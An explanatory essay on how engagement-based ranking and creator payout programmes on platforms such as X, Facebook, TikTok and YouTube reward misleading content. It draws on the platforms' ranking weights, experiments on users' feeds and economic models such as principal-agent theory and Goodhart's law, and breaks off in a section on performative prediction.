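# How engagement-based ranking and payouts reward creators for deception

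## What do platforms pay creators for, and how does ranking decide it?

Most large social media platforms use engagement-based ranking to decide what each user sees. YouTube, Facebook, TikTok and X each hold far more posts and videos than anyone could look at, so software estimates how a user would react to each candidate and puts those with the best estimates first. These reactions are recorded actions such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and shares, together called engagement. The ranking system consists of the learned model that makes the estimates and the rule that turns them into an order.

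Creators make nearly all of this material. A creator is anyone outside the platform company who posts, whether a teacher, a newspaper or an automated account. Platforms don't employ creators, but they pay many of them through payout programmes, which share part of the platform's revenue according to how each creator's content performs. Rio (2025) estimated in *Beyond Content* that social media platforms paid out more than $20 billion to over 6 million accounts in 2024.

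Under this arrangement, a creator can earn views without giving anyone anything of value. Rio, who runs the nonprofit WHAT TO FIX, searched social media for news after the March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar and found photographs of rubble from earlier disasters in places like Turkey and Syria. Another picture, made with an AI image generator, showed old temples from Myanmar's central plain in the middle of a city. Rio attributes such posts to money, since searches surge after a disaster, payout programmes turn the resulting views into income, and the person posting needs no connection to the place. The account is plausible, and Rio reports seeing the pattern repeatedly, but outsiders cannot check it against payment records because the platforms do not disclose whom they pay, how much, or for which posts.

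### The loop from post to payment

Platforms want attention they can sell to advertisers, users want something worth their time, and creators want an audience and the benefits it brings. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) presents an economic model of this market. In the model, attention is scarce, and the platform can either use it to show advertisements or direct it to creators, who then work harder and make content that attracts more attention.

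The process is a loop that starts with a post. On TikTok alone, people upload about 34 million videos a day. When a user opens the app, the platform gathers candidate posts, and its model predicts what the user would do with each one. The ranking system uses these predictions to order the posts, and that order determines each post's exposure, meaning how many people see it and how prominently it appears.

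Creators turn exposure into money, mostly outside the platforms' payout programmes. A market projection that Chen and colleagues cite puts sponsored content at 59% of US social media creators' revenue in 2026, against 24.4% for platform payouts and 8.2% for affiliate marketing (commission on sales). Sponsors also pay for an audience, so a creator whom no platform pays still has a financial reason to care about ranking. The reward signal is what a creator gets back from the platform for a piece of content, whether exposure, money or both.

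Creators study that signal by watching dashboards and audience responses to learn which subjects, formats and tones reach the most people, according to Cinque (2026) in *Why Meta is paying for controversial content*, a media scholar's article for The Conversation. Facebook shows its paid creators their approximate earnings per 1,000 views. X lets anyone who has posted ten or more times in the past month download a file listing any labels it has put on their account or posts, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Creators can also get advice from people who study the ranking code. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick went through a new release of X's code in early December 2026 and made two lists for creators, one of things to do and one of things to avoid. Creators don't need to understand how ranking works, though, because they can try ten things and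 repeat the one that did best.

Retraining the platform's model completes a feedback loop. The model learns from records of how people responded to earlier posts, so once creators change what they make, later training uses the changed material. If exaggerated headlines drew clicks last month, this month's data will contain more of them. This step is an inference from how such models work, and little about it is public. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment by a German media research institute on one of X's code releases, pointed out that information about the training data was missing.

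### How a ranking score works

A ranking score is a sum. For one user and one post, the model estimates the probability *p* of each action the user might take. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight *w* and adds up the products:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The model produces the probabilities, but people at the company set the weights according to how much the company wants each kind of action.

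X describes its final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement. The platform had already published a formula in 2023, when it was still Twitter. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted that negative feedback carried a high weight, and warned that platforms change their weights often. X added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walk-through of that release, counts about sixty predictions for every post, including whether the user will like it, reply, repost it, copy the link, follow the author, mute or report, and how many seconds the user will spend looking at it. A like had a weight of 0.5, an ordinary reply 5 and a copied link 20.

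X has gone on adjusting the numbers. These are the main weights that Mick, also with an AI model's help, found in the code in early December:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reply to an original post, where user and author follow each other | 20 |
| Copying the link | 20 |
| Sending the post to a friend by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Like | 0.708 |
| Click | 0.274 |
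| Bookmark | 0 |
| Block | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −55.72 |
| Mute | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

Each list is one person's reading of a large codebase, but the lists match on the figures that X seems not to have changed, such as 20 for a copied link and −234 for a report.

The weights in the table multiply predictions about how one particular viewer will respond, made before that viewer has done anything, so a report does not cancel 330 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cites a long comment in X's code that explains this. Large weights go with rare actions, which would otherwise have little effect on the score. Suppose a user has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.1% chance of marking it "not interested". With the December weights, the like prediction adds 0.035 to the score and the "not interested" prediction subtracts 0.056, so the less likely action has the larger effect.

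In the August code, X adjusted each post's score after computing the sum. It multiplied the score by 0.75 if the user did not follow the account. It also reduced the scores of further posts by the same author, to 62.5% for the second and 43.75% for the third, with a floor of 25%, which made flooding the feed less profitable. It occasionally raised a post from a small account to around fifteenth place to give newcomers some chance of being seen. Of the few thousand candidates, 35 reached the user.

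In both readings, the weights apply to actions a user might take or to time spent, and none applies to an estimate of whether a post is true. X does act against some manipulation by other means. In November 2026 it added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click, and it says a post with the reply label gets no credit for predicted replies. Mick thought this penalty was probably live but could not confirm it, because one switch is missing from the public code. Either way, the label covers only posts that fish for replies, so it would not apply to a false story that people argue about unprompted.

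### Staying online, being recommended, being paid

Cinque distinguishes three decisions that Facebook makes about a post. Its community standards determine whether the post may stay online, its recommendation systems influence how widely it spreads, and its monetization rules determine whether it earns money. Arguments about false content on social media often conflate these decisions.

A platform can keep a post up without recommending it or paying its creator. Facebook leaves some material up but keeps it out of recommendations. A post that millions see may earn nothing because its author is not in the payout programme. Under its advertiser-suitability rules, YouTube can limit the income from a hateful or incendiary video that stays online. X runs a visibility check separate from its ranking score, which can show the post, cover it with a notice the user can tap through, or drop it. According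 to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, posts from accounts a user doesn't follow face 26 checks that posts from followed accounts skip, so the same post can reach an author's followers but be dropped from everyone else's feed.

Cinque argues that paying creators goes further than tolerating their posts, because it creates a commercial relationship between the platform and the creator and gives the creator a reason to make more of whatever performed. Rio argues on similar grounds that regulators should treat payment systems as a policy question connected to moderation and recommendation but distinct from both. In 2025, Rio observed that neither the EU's Digital Services Act nor Britain's Online Safety Act squarely did so. Rio does not object to revenue sharing itself, and would like honest creators and news outlets to get more of the revenue.

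In August 2026, ABC News Verify, the fact-checking team at Australia's public broadcaster, found that Facebook was paying Australian accounts with reported white nationalist, neo-Nazi or anti-vaccine links. This finding doesn't measure deception, and the accounts' earnings are not public. Meta, which owns Facebook, replied that creators who break its policies lose their earnings. Stopping payments in this way, with or without removing the content, is called demonetization. It can fail. The Social Science Research Council's *(De)monetizing Repeat Disinformers* presents research that found Facebook pages still in the payout programme despite long records of failed fact-checks.

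### What the programmes pay for

YouTube has the simplest rule of the large platforms. According to Cinque, its terms give creators 55% of net advertising revenue from the watch page, where ordinary videos play, and 45% of the revenue from Shorts, its short videos. A channel must reach a minimum amount of viewing before it can join, and YouTube will raise that minimum for new applicants in February 2027. Income depends on the advertising that a video carries. Likes and replies don't add to that income directly, though they may help the video reach more people.

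TikTok uses its own formula. According to The Blog Herald's *TikTok's Creator Rewards Program and YouTube's new watch-hour wall* (2026), creators must be at least 18, have 10,000 followers and have drawn 100,000 views in the past 30 days to join. Videos must be original and run for at least a minute. Payment starts once a video has 1,000 qualified views (views the platform accepts as eligible) in the For You feed, TikTok's main stream of recommendations. The amount depends on originality, how long people watch, how well the video serves searches, and engagement. A separate reward depends on how long people watch advertisements. Cinque writes that viewers' location and the value of the advertising also affect pay.

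Meta created Facebook's programme in 2024 by merging several older schemes. It covers videos, stories, photographs and text. Creators can register an interest, but Meta decides whom to invite and publishes no criteria. Since March 2026 the company has put more emphasis on qualified views, longer watch time and what it describes as deeper engagement, but it does not disclose how it weighs them.

Facebook paid creators nearly $3 billion in 2025. EMARKETER's *Meta monetization checks keep flowing to pages that break its rules*, drawing on the ABC investigation, puts the number of accounts at around 16.2 million, which works out to an average of about $185 per account for the year. Meta does not publish how earnings were distributed, but with that average, no more than half the accounts can have earned over $370. So the payout is small for most participants, and a creator who wants to make a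 living from it needs either a very successful page or many cheap ones.

X has pursued yet another course and since September 2026 has paid for impressions on the home feeds of its premium subscribers.

On TikTok and Facebook, engagement can raise a creator's earnings in two ways, because it helps decide how many people see a post and also enters the payment formula. On YouTube, it raises earnings mainly by increasing exposure. Under all these schemes, a creator who wins more eligible attention generally earns more, and platforms need separate rules to catch attention that was gained improperly.

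### From score to income

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a town's water has passed its yearly safety test. One creator reports the result, and another falsely claims that officials are hiding contamination. The platform scores only likes, with a weight of 1, and replies, with a weight of 10, the same ratio as in X's August code. Its model predicts that a typical user has a 5% chance of liking the accurate post and a 1% chance of replying to it. For the misleading post, it predicts a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply.

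Accurate post: (1 × 0.05) + (10 × 0.01) = 0.15

Misleading post: (1 × 0.04) + (10 × 0.05) = 0.54

If views are proportional to scores and the accurate post gets 100,000 views, the misleading post gets 360,000. At $1 per thousand views, the accurate post earns $100 and the misleading one earns $360. Users were a little less likely to like the misleading post, but it scored higher because they were more likely to reply, and a reply correcting the error counts as much as a reply thanking the author.

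In a real feed, a user sees only a few dozen posts out of thousands, so a slightly lower score can mean no views at all, rather than somewhat fewer as in the example. Chen and colleagues derive a similar jump in their model, which they call an attention cliff. Creators below a certain level of ability receive no attention, and those just above it receive a definite amount. In that model, creators' effort always goes into quality, and viewers respond to quality. The water example adds the possibility of drawing attention with a false headline.

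Negative feedback could also reverse the result. In August, X's weight for "not interested" was −43.2, about 86 times the size of its weight for a like. At that ratio, the misleading post in the example loses its whole lead if users are about 0.45 percentage points more likely to reject it than to reject the accurate one. This is a serious counterweight, but it depends on users pressing the button, which they may well do if they see through the water story. Users who believe the story have little reason to press it and may be grateful for the warning.

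### Deception, proxies and equilibrium

Deception here means content that gains engagement by leading people to believe or expect something false. The water story is an example of a false belief, and so is a claim that Silverman (2025) describes in *As Facebook abandons fact-checking, it's also offering bonuses for viral content*. Hours after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Facebook users spread the false news that the US immigration enforcement agency was paying a bounty for reports of undocumented people. A headline creates a false expectation when it promises a revelation that the video never delivers. A genuine photograph can also deceive, if the caption says that a picture taken in Syria was taken in Myanmar.

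Unlike ordinary usage, this definition doesn't require the creator to intend to mislead, because platforms pay the same for views whether the creator invented the rumour or sincerely passed it on.

Anger, sensationalism and low quality can all accompany deception, but they are different from it. An accurate report of cruelty may enrage its readers, and a soothing post about a miracle cure may be a lie. A true story can have a breathless headline, and a blurry or tedious video may mislead nobody. Researchers often measure these traits because they are easier to detect in bulk than falsehood. Cinque cites a large 2025 study in which posts with moral and emotional wording were shared more, though the strength of the effect varied. True posts can use such wording too. Another study Cinque mentions found that misinformation provoked more outrage than trustworthy reporting did, and that the outrage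 helped it spread. Neither result shows why the creators posted what they did.

Some cases are borderline. Cinque describes "meme factories" in countries such as Indonesia, India and China that post on pages supporting One Nation, an Australian political party, without really knowing who its leader is. Each post might contain only slogans and opinions, with no untrue sentences, but it still deceives readers if they respond because they think the author is a fellow supporter.

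Deception is one kind of gaming, which is effort that raises a creator's measured score while lowering user value. User value is how much content benefits the person who sees it, as that person would judge if well informed. Platforms cannot measure this directly, so they optimize proxies, which are measurable stand-ins such as clicks and minutes spent. Similarly, a restaurant owner who cannot taste every dish might judge the cooking by how many plates come back empty. This works fairly well until the cooks find out and serve smaller portions, which empties more plates without improving the food.

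A creator's best choice may depend on what other creators do. Economists call a situation an equilibrium when nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. If the front rows at a concert stand, the people behind them must stand to see, and soon everyone is standing with much the same view as before. Anyone who sits down alone sees nothing. Creators are in an equilibrium when none of them can do better by changing only their own content. With the payments in the water example, a creator who gave up misleading posts while the others carried on would go from $360 to $100, even if users would much prefer a feed of accurate posts.

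## How far does engagement depart from what users value?

Ranking by engagement would do little harm if people mostly clicked on, watched and answered things they were glad to have seen. Platforms that rank this way assume that people's choices show what they want, which economists call revealed preference. This assumption can fail even when no creator is exploiting it. It is harder to say how badly it fails. The best direct measurement, from Twitter in 2023, found almost no gap between engagement and what users value for the feed as a whole, and a modest gap for political posts.

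### Two selves, one feed

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as two selves who share control of a viewing session. If the video that just played appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing that the impulsive self will sometimes take over. The researchers treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones.

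Four quantities describe a session:

- *v* is the average value of a video to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in that time.
- *q*, the **span**, is the chance after each video that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p*, the **moreishness**, is the chance that a video pulls the impulsive self on to the next one.

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and each of these brings a net gain of v − W. After that, the user gains nothing from watching but carries on until a video fails to tempt the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) videos on average, each at a cost of W in lost time. So:

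videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

user value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second figure would be negative, the user never opens the app, and both figures are zero. The table uses invented numbers, with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Videos watched | User value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Longer span | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
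| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| Too moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

A platform can count the videos but can't directly observe the values in the last column. When sessions lengthen from five videos to eight, the user may be getting 8 units of value or only 2, and the company can't tell which from session length alone. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only moreishness, the setting that maximizes viewing leaves the user with exactly zero value. Just past that setting, the user quits altogether, even though the viewing figures had looked good for a long time.

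Tempting content isn't always bad for people. Suppose that more tempting videos are also better, so that v is 2 + p instead of 2. User value then climbs from 5 to a peak of about 6.5 at p = 0.55, where the user watches a little over six videos per session. Up to that point, engagement is a decent guide to user value. But a platform that keeps pushing for engagement will go on to p = 0.9, where the user watches more than fourteen videos and gains nothing.

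All of this can happen without corporate greed. The platform in the model aims only to make its users happy, but it mistakes long sessions for satisfaction.

The model assumes that users judge correctly, on average, what a visit will be worth to them, and deception undermines that assumption. In the third row of the table, if misleading titles make users expect 2 from each video when the true figure is 1.2, they open the app expecting a gain of 2 and come away with a loss of 2. They may keep returning until experience corrects their estimate.

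### What Twitter users said they wanted

To measure the gap, researchers have to ask people about particular posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, which *PNAS Nexus* published in 2025. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking system would have shown each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants went through both sets in random order and reported, for each tweet, the author's emotions and their own, whether it was political, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

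The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one. The differences are in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely answers varied within the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
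| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Engagement ranking changed the tone of the feed much more than it changed users' satisfaction, and for tweets in general users were slightly more satisfied with the ranked feed. Readers felt a little happier with the engagement feed, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. For political tweets, users preferred what they would have seen without ranking, although Twitter's own experiments had shown that the engagement feed kept people on the site longer.

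The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the audit recorded each feed at a single moment. GPT-4, a language model, labelled the tone of the same tweets and produced a similar pattern, which is a useful check on the tone results.

Replies may account for part of the mismatch. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They compared each user's answers to a questionnaire on 19 personal values, such as tolerance and hedonism, with the values expressed in that user's feeds. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match their values, while posts that X's ranking system was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with them.

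According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), participants mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but their replies did not follow this pattern. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the ranking system seemed to learn disproportionately from them. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes the finding more broadly as a tendency to engage more with disagreeable content, but this seems to hold for replies and not for likes.

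This study was observational, so it cannot show that replies caused the mismatch. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave this idea some support in August 2026, though he published no data. He wrote that predicted replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", and that multiplying their weight by 15 for friends' posts had cut it by an order of magnitude. If he is right, much of the gap came from one badly chosen weight, and measurements from 2023 and 2024 may overstate the problem on X today.

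### What happens when researchers change the feed

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment that hid toxic text from some of 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. A browser extension hid any text that a classifier expected at least three in ten people to call toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough that it might drive someone out of a discussion. This removed 7% of posts and comments. Users who had toxic text hidden spent 9% less time on Facebook, about 1.3 minutes a day, and saw 27% fewer advertisements there. They also spent more time on other websites, mainly other social media.

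Toxic material holds attention, but that doesn't settle whether people are better off with it. A user may dislike a nasty post and still be unable to resist the comments. To test this, the same researchers ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. The researchers also asked how much money participants would want for reading similar posts later. There was only suggestive evidence that people wanted more for a hateful post than a neutral one. They wanted no more for a profane post than for a milder version, and they found the profane one more entertaining. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues kept the finding on curiosity in the abstract of their May 2026 revision but dropped the earlier remark about welfare, which was sensible given the mixed results.

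The largest experiment took place on an Indian video platform similar to TikTok, which *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) calls TipTop. Kalra worked with the company to give 2 million users randomly chosen posts, while 6 million others kept their personalized feeds. Over a month, users with the random feed viewed 27% fewer toxic posts and spent 35% less time on the platform. They also viewed 14% fewer posts overall, so roughly half the fall in toxic viewing came from looking at less. A random feed ignores everything a person likes, including music and religious videos, so the 35% drop measures the effect of personalization as a whole, not how much people want hateful posts.

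Ranking can also raise engagement without any visible effect on how people feel. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 SD but had no significant effect on well-being. General well-being is, however, a coarse measure for judging a feed setting.

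Feeds designed to be socially beneficial do not automatically please people more. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 participants over six months. Some favoured constructive posts that might appeal across political divides, and one added news from 95 credible outlets. Time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day, which suggests that X's ranking was not maximizing time spent, while time on the other two platforms fell. Across all three, users reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 SD. But in a Bluesky study described in Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), a redesigned feed showed people less toxic material without reducing their enjoyment.

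### Tone and truth

None of these experiments tested whether the posts in people's feeds were true. Milli and colleagues measured emotion, partisanship and hostility. The toxicity experiments measured rudeness and abuse, and Epstein and colleagues measured how well posts matched users' personal values.

Two results come closer to measuring falsehood. Gauthier and colleagues found that posts from news organizations made up 11% of X's ranked feed, compared with 27% of the chronological one. This doesn't show whether the posts that took their place were less accurate. Stray and colleagues tested participants' knowledge of the news and found no significant effect from any of their rankings, even the one that added credible news. But knowledge of current events is a poor measure of how much falsehood people's feeds contain.

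In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults clearly distinguished the news posts that draw engagement from those an ideal feed would put first, and trustworthiness was one of the qualities they weighed. This shows that they want reliable news, but not how often engagement ranking fails to give it to them.

Averages could also miss the problem. Stray and colleagues cite several studies in which most users rarely came across misleading content. If a minority of users sees most of it, a ranking system could do those people real harm while hardly changing the average feed. Researchers have so far shown that engagement ranking changes the tone of feeds in ways that people partly dislike, but we would need separate evidence to show that it also favours falsehood.

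### Perhaps people want what they click on

A defender of engagement ranking can accept all these findings and still argue that people choose this material and a platform should not overrule them. Kalra's experiment is the best evidence for this argument. When the supply of toxic posts fell, the users who had previously viewed the most of them reduced their use of TipTop the most, and the most affected users moved to other apps. Among all treated users, the chance of sharing a toxic post after viewing one rose by 18%. A survey afterwards found no difference in political attitudes between the groups. Kalra concludes that behaviour on the platform mostly reflects users' existing tastes.

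A platform that filters posts for users' own good may also be wrong about what is good for them. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (2026), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues describe an experiment with 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit, in which they hid toxic posts from some of them for six weeks. Those users' symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 SD, and their loneliness increased by 0.34 SD. Hiding a similar share of harmless posts at random had no such effect. The researchers suspect that the filter cut people off from what their friends and their own political side were arguing about. If so, some unpleasant posts benefit readers in ways they might not think to mention in a survey.

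The same paper summarizes two experiments in which people deactivated Facebook before an American election. Their emotional well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations in 2018 and about 0.06 in 2020. These gains are small, but on the revealed-preference view well-being should have fallen, since the participants had been choosing to use Facebook. Even the model of Kleinberg and colleagues doesn't predict a gain, because its users stay away from an app that isn't worth their time. Real users seem either to misjudge whether an app is worth their time or to keep using it when they know it isn't.

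Stated preferences add information that regret cannot, because they concern particular posts. A platform that asks users what they want and ranks accordingly still defers to the people who clicked, but gives weight to their considered answers. Those answers can differ greatly from their clicks. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants arranged their feeds according to their own values, and the resulting order was uncorrelated with the engagement ranking.

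Ranking by users' considered answers also has drawbacks. Milli and colleagues used their participants' answers to build a third feed from the same twenty or so tweets. It contained less anger and partisanship than the engagement feed, but almost all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents. Attacks on those opponents remained about as common as before. Twenty tweets is a small pool, and a platform with thousands to choose from might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome. Still, if platforms rank by stated preference, some people will ask for a more one-sided feed. Their answers may also reflect the kind of reader they would like to be.

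So the reply justifies giving users' own judgments more weight, especially on political content, but not removing every rude post for the reader's benefit. Relying on those judgments also gives little protection against a successful lie, because people who believe the false story about contaminated water will say in a survey that they welcome such warnings.

The argument that users freely choose what they read is weak here too. Someone who opens an online quarrel gets what they chose and can decide whether it was worth the time. But people open a warning about the water supply to find out whether the water is safe to drink, and a false warning doesn't tell them that, however long they spend reading it.

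## Why would paying others for engagement push them toward deception?

Engagement differs from user value whether or not creators notice, but paying creators by engagement gives them a reason to look for the gap. Economists worked out what such incentives tend to lead to long before social media feeds existed.

### Paying for what can be counted

Economists call someone who pays for work the principal and someone who does it the agent. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied agents whose job has several parts, only some of which the principal can measure. One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect curiosity and good writing, which the tests don't measure. Both may be right, because incentive pay affects which tasks people work on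 as well as how hard they work. Some people also cheat. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave her geography students answers to the state tests to improve her own rating.

In their model of a home-repair job, the contractor can spend time on finishing punctually, which the homeowner can measure, or on care and courtesy, which the homeowner can't. The contractor finds an hour of either equally demanding, and for a flat fee will willingly work a certain number of hours and divide them as the homeowner asks. But with any bonus for punctuality, however small, the contractor will spend all the time on punctuality. If the job is worthless without some care, the homeowner does best to pay a flat fee with no bonus.

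*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) cites a case closer to deception. A garage that pays its mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to tell customers that their cars need repairs when they don't. The garage can count repairs but can't easily check a diagnosis. Similarly, a platform can count replies and minutes watched but can't easily check whether a post is deceptive.

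### One creator, two kinds of effort

A small model shows when this kind of pay hurts users. A creator chooses an amount of quality, *q*, and an amount of deception, *d*. Each unit of either brings in one unit of engagement, for which the platform pays *r*. The cost of effort rises faster and faster as the creator does more, and *k* sets how costly deception is compared with quality:

creator's profit = r(q + d) − q²/2 − kd²/2

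The creator adds quality until one more unit would cost as much as it earns, and does the same with deception. The next unit of quality costs q and the next unit of deception costs kd, so the best choice is q = r and d = r/k. If each unit of deception does users harm *h*, then:

user value = q − hd = r(1 − h/k)

When h exceeds k, the bracket is negative and higher pay makes users worse off. With r = 1, k = 0.5 and h = 1, the creator produces one unit of quality and two of deception, and user value is −1. The table keeps h at 1 and varies r and k.

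| Pay (r) | Cost of deception (k) | Quality | Deception | Engagement | User value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Doubling the pay doubles engagement whether deception is easy or hard, so engagement figures such as session length don't show whether users are better or worse off.

Quality also rises with pay here, because deceiving people doesn't take time away from honest work. The creator is more like a manager who works hard and also manipulates the accounts, a possibility Holmstrom and Milgrom mention in passing, than like the teacher who gives up teaching curiosity for test practice. If the two kinds of effort compete for the creator's time, the result is worse. Adding 0.25qd to the creator's costs in the first row cuts quality from 1 to about 0.57. Adding 0.5qd cuts it to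 zero, and user value falls to −2.

Users can make deception less rewarding by clicking "not interested" and filing reports. If these actions cancelled half of what deception earns, the creator in the first row would choose one unit of deception instead of two, and user value would rise from −1 to zero. But as the water story showed, this works only against deception that people notice.

We can't get real values for h and k from the model. The drawbacks of deception, which k measures, include the time spent making something up, the risk of losing followers or payments, and a bad conscience. A newspaper with a reputation to protect probably has a high k, while someone running twenty anonymous pages may have a very low one. The same payout programme could therefore improve the newspaper's work and make the anonymous pages more harmful.

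### How a whole population shifts

Real creators may not calculate as the creator in the model does, but the mix of content on a platform can still shift toward deception in three ways.

An existing creator who has never thought about deception may find that vaguer titles and more alarming claims get more views, and gradually use more of them.

Deceptive creators can gain exposure and income even if nobody changes their habits. Suppose 10% of posts are misleading and, as in the water example, each gets 3.6 times as many views as an accurate one. Misleading posts then get 29% of all views and of the resulting income. If creators spend their earnings on making more posts, 29% of next month's posts will be misleading, and they will get 59% of the views. The month after that, they will get 84%. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, mention this kind of evolutionary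 selection as one of the pressures that can separate a measure from its goal.

**Newcomers copy what seems to pay.** Anyone can see a post's view count, so a person starting a page for money will sensibly begin with whatever seems to be working. The meme factories posting for One Nation would fit this pattern. Copying is hard to document, however, because two people can make the same post independently.

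The monthly figures hold only if misleading posts keep their advantage however many there are, which is unlikely. People tire of false alarms, and creators who use the same trick compete for the same viewers.

All of these routes can lead to deception even if the platform doesn't want it. A company might give replies a high weight because it hopes for conversation, and pay for views because it wants to keep good creators. The second route works just as well if every creator believes what they post.

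### When a measure becomes a target

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what people want when its designers can specify that only imperfectly. Engagement ranking has an alignment problem because platforms train it on engagement, which is a proxy for what people want. Paying creators for engagement makes the problem worse by giving them a financial reason to increase the proxy.

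In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several ways this can happen. The simplest happens even if nobody changes their behavior in response to the measure. If engagement equals user value plus unrelated noise, the posts with the most engagement will tend to have a lot of noise as well as value.

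How much this matters depends on how extreme the noise can get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, showed that normally distributed noise does only mild damage. But if very large errors are more common than very large values, then among the top scorers, a higher score goes with *lower* value. This could matter a great deal for feeds, because they are made of top scorers. Finding out which case applies to a real platform would require measuring user value at the extremes.

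Payout programmes better fit another of Manheim and Garrabrant's categories, the cobra effect. In the story behind the name, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The reward gave people a reason to increase the number of dead cobras, and they found a way to do it that the officials hadn't thought of. Payouts likewise give creators a reason to increase engagement, and deception is one way to do it.

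*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this kind of contest as a game with two players. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and Contestant can then alter what Jury sees, at a cost. In the paper's example, a school learns that children from homes with many books do well and admits students on that basis, so parents fill the attic with books that nobody reads. Acceptance is worth 2 more to Contestant than rejection, so Contestant will accept any cost below 2 to change the outcome.

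Jury can plan for this. Suppose each book costs 0.02, so buying up to 99 is worthwhile. A school that wants families who already own more than 100 books can set the bar at 200, and exactly those families will reach it. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on data about spam from a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little. They also warned that keeping the rule secret is a weak defence, since outsiders can often work it out from the results, as creators do from their dashboards.

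The unread books fool the school into a wrong prediction, but an engagement ranking system is correct when it predicts that a false story about the water supply will attract many replies. Better prediction therefore won't fix this problem, and retraining may even make it worse.

### Models that change their own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied models whose predictions change the thing they predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Write *θ* for the model's settings, *D(θ)* for the data that the world produces once the model is in use, and *ℓ* for the prediction error. A model θ* is performatively stable if it has the lowest average error on the data that it brings about itself:

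θ* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ*)

Retraining a stable model changes nothing, because the model is already the best fit to the new data.

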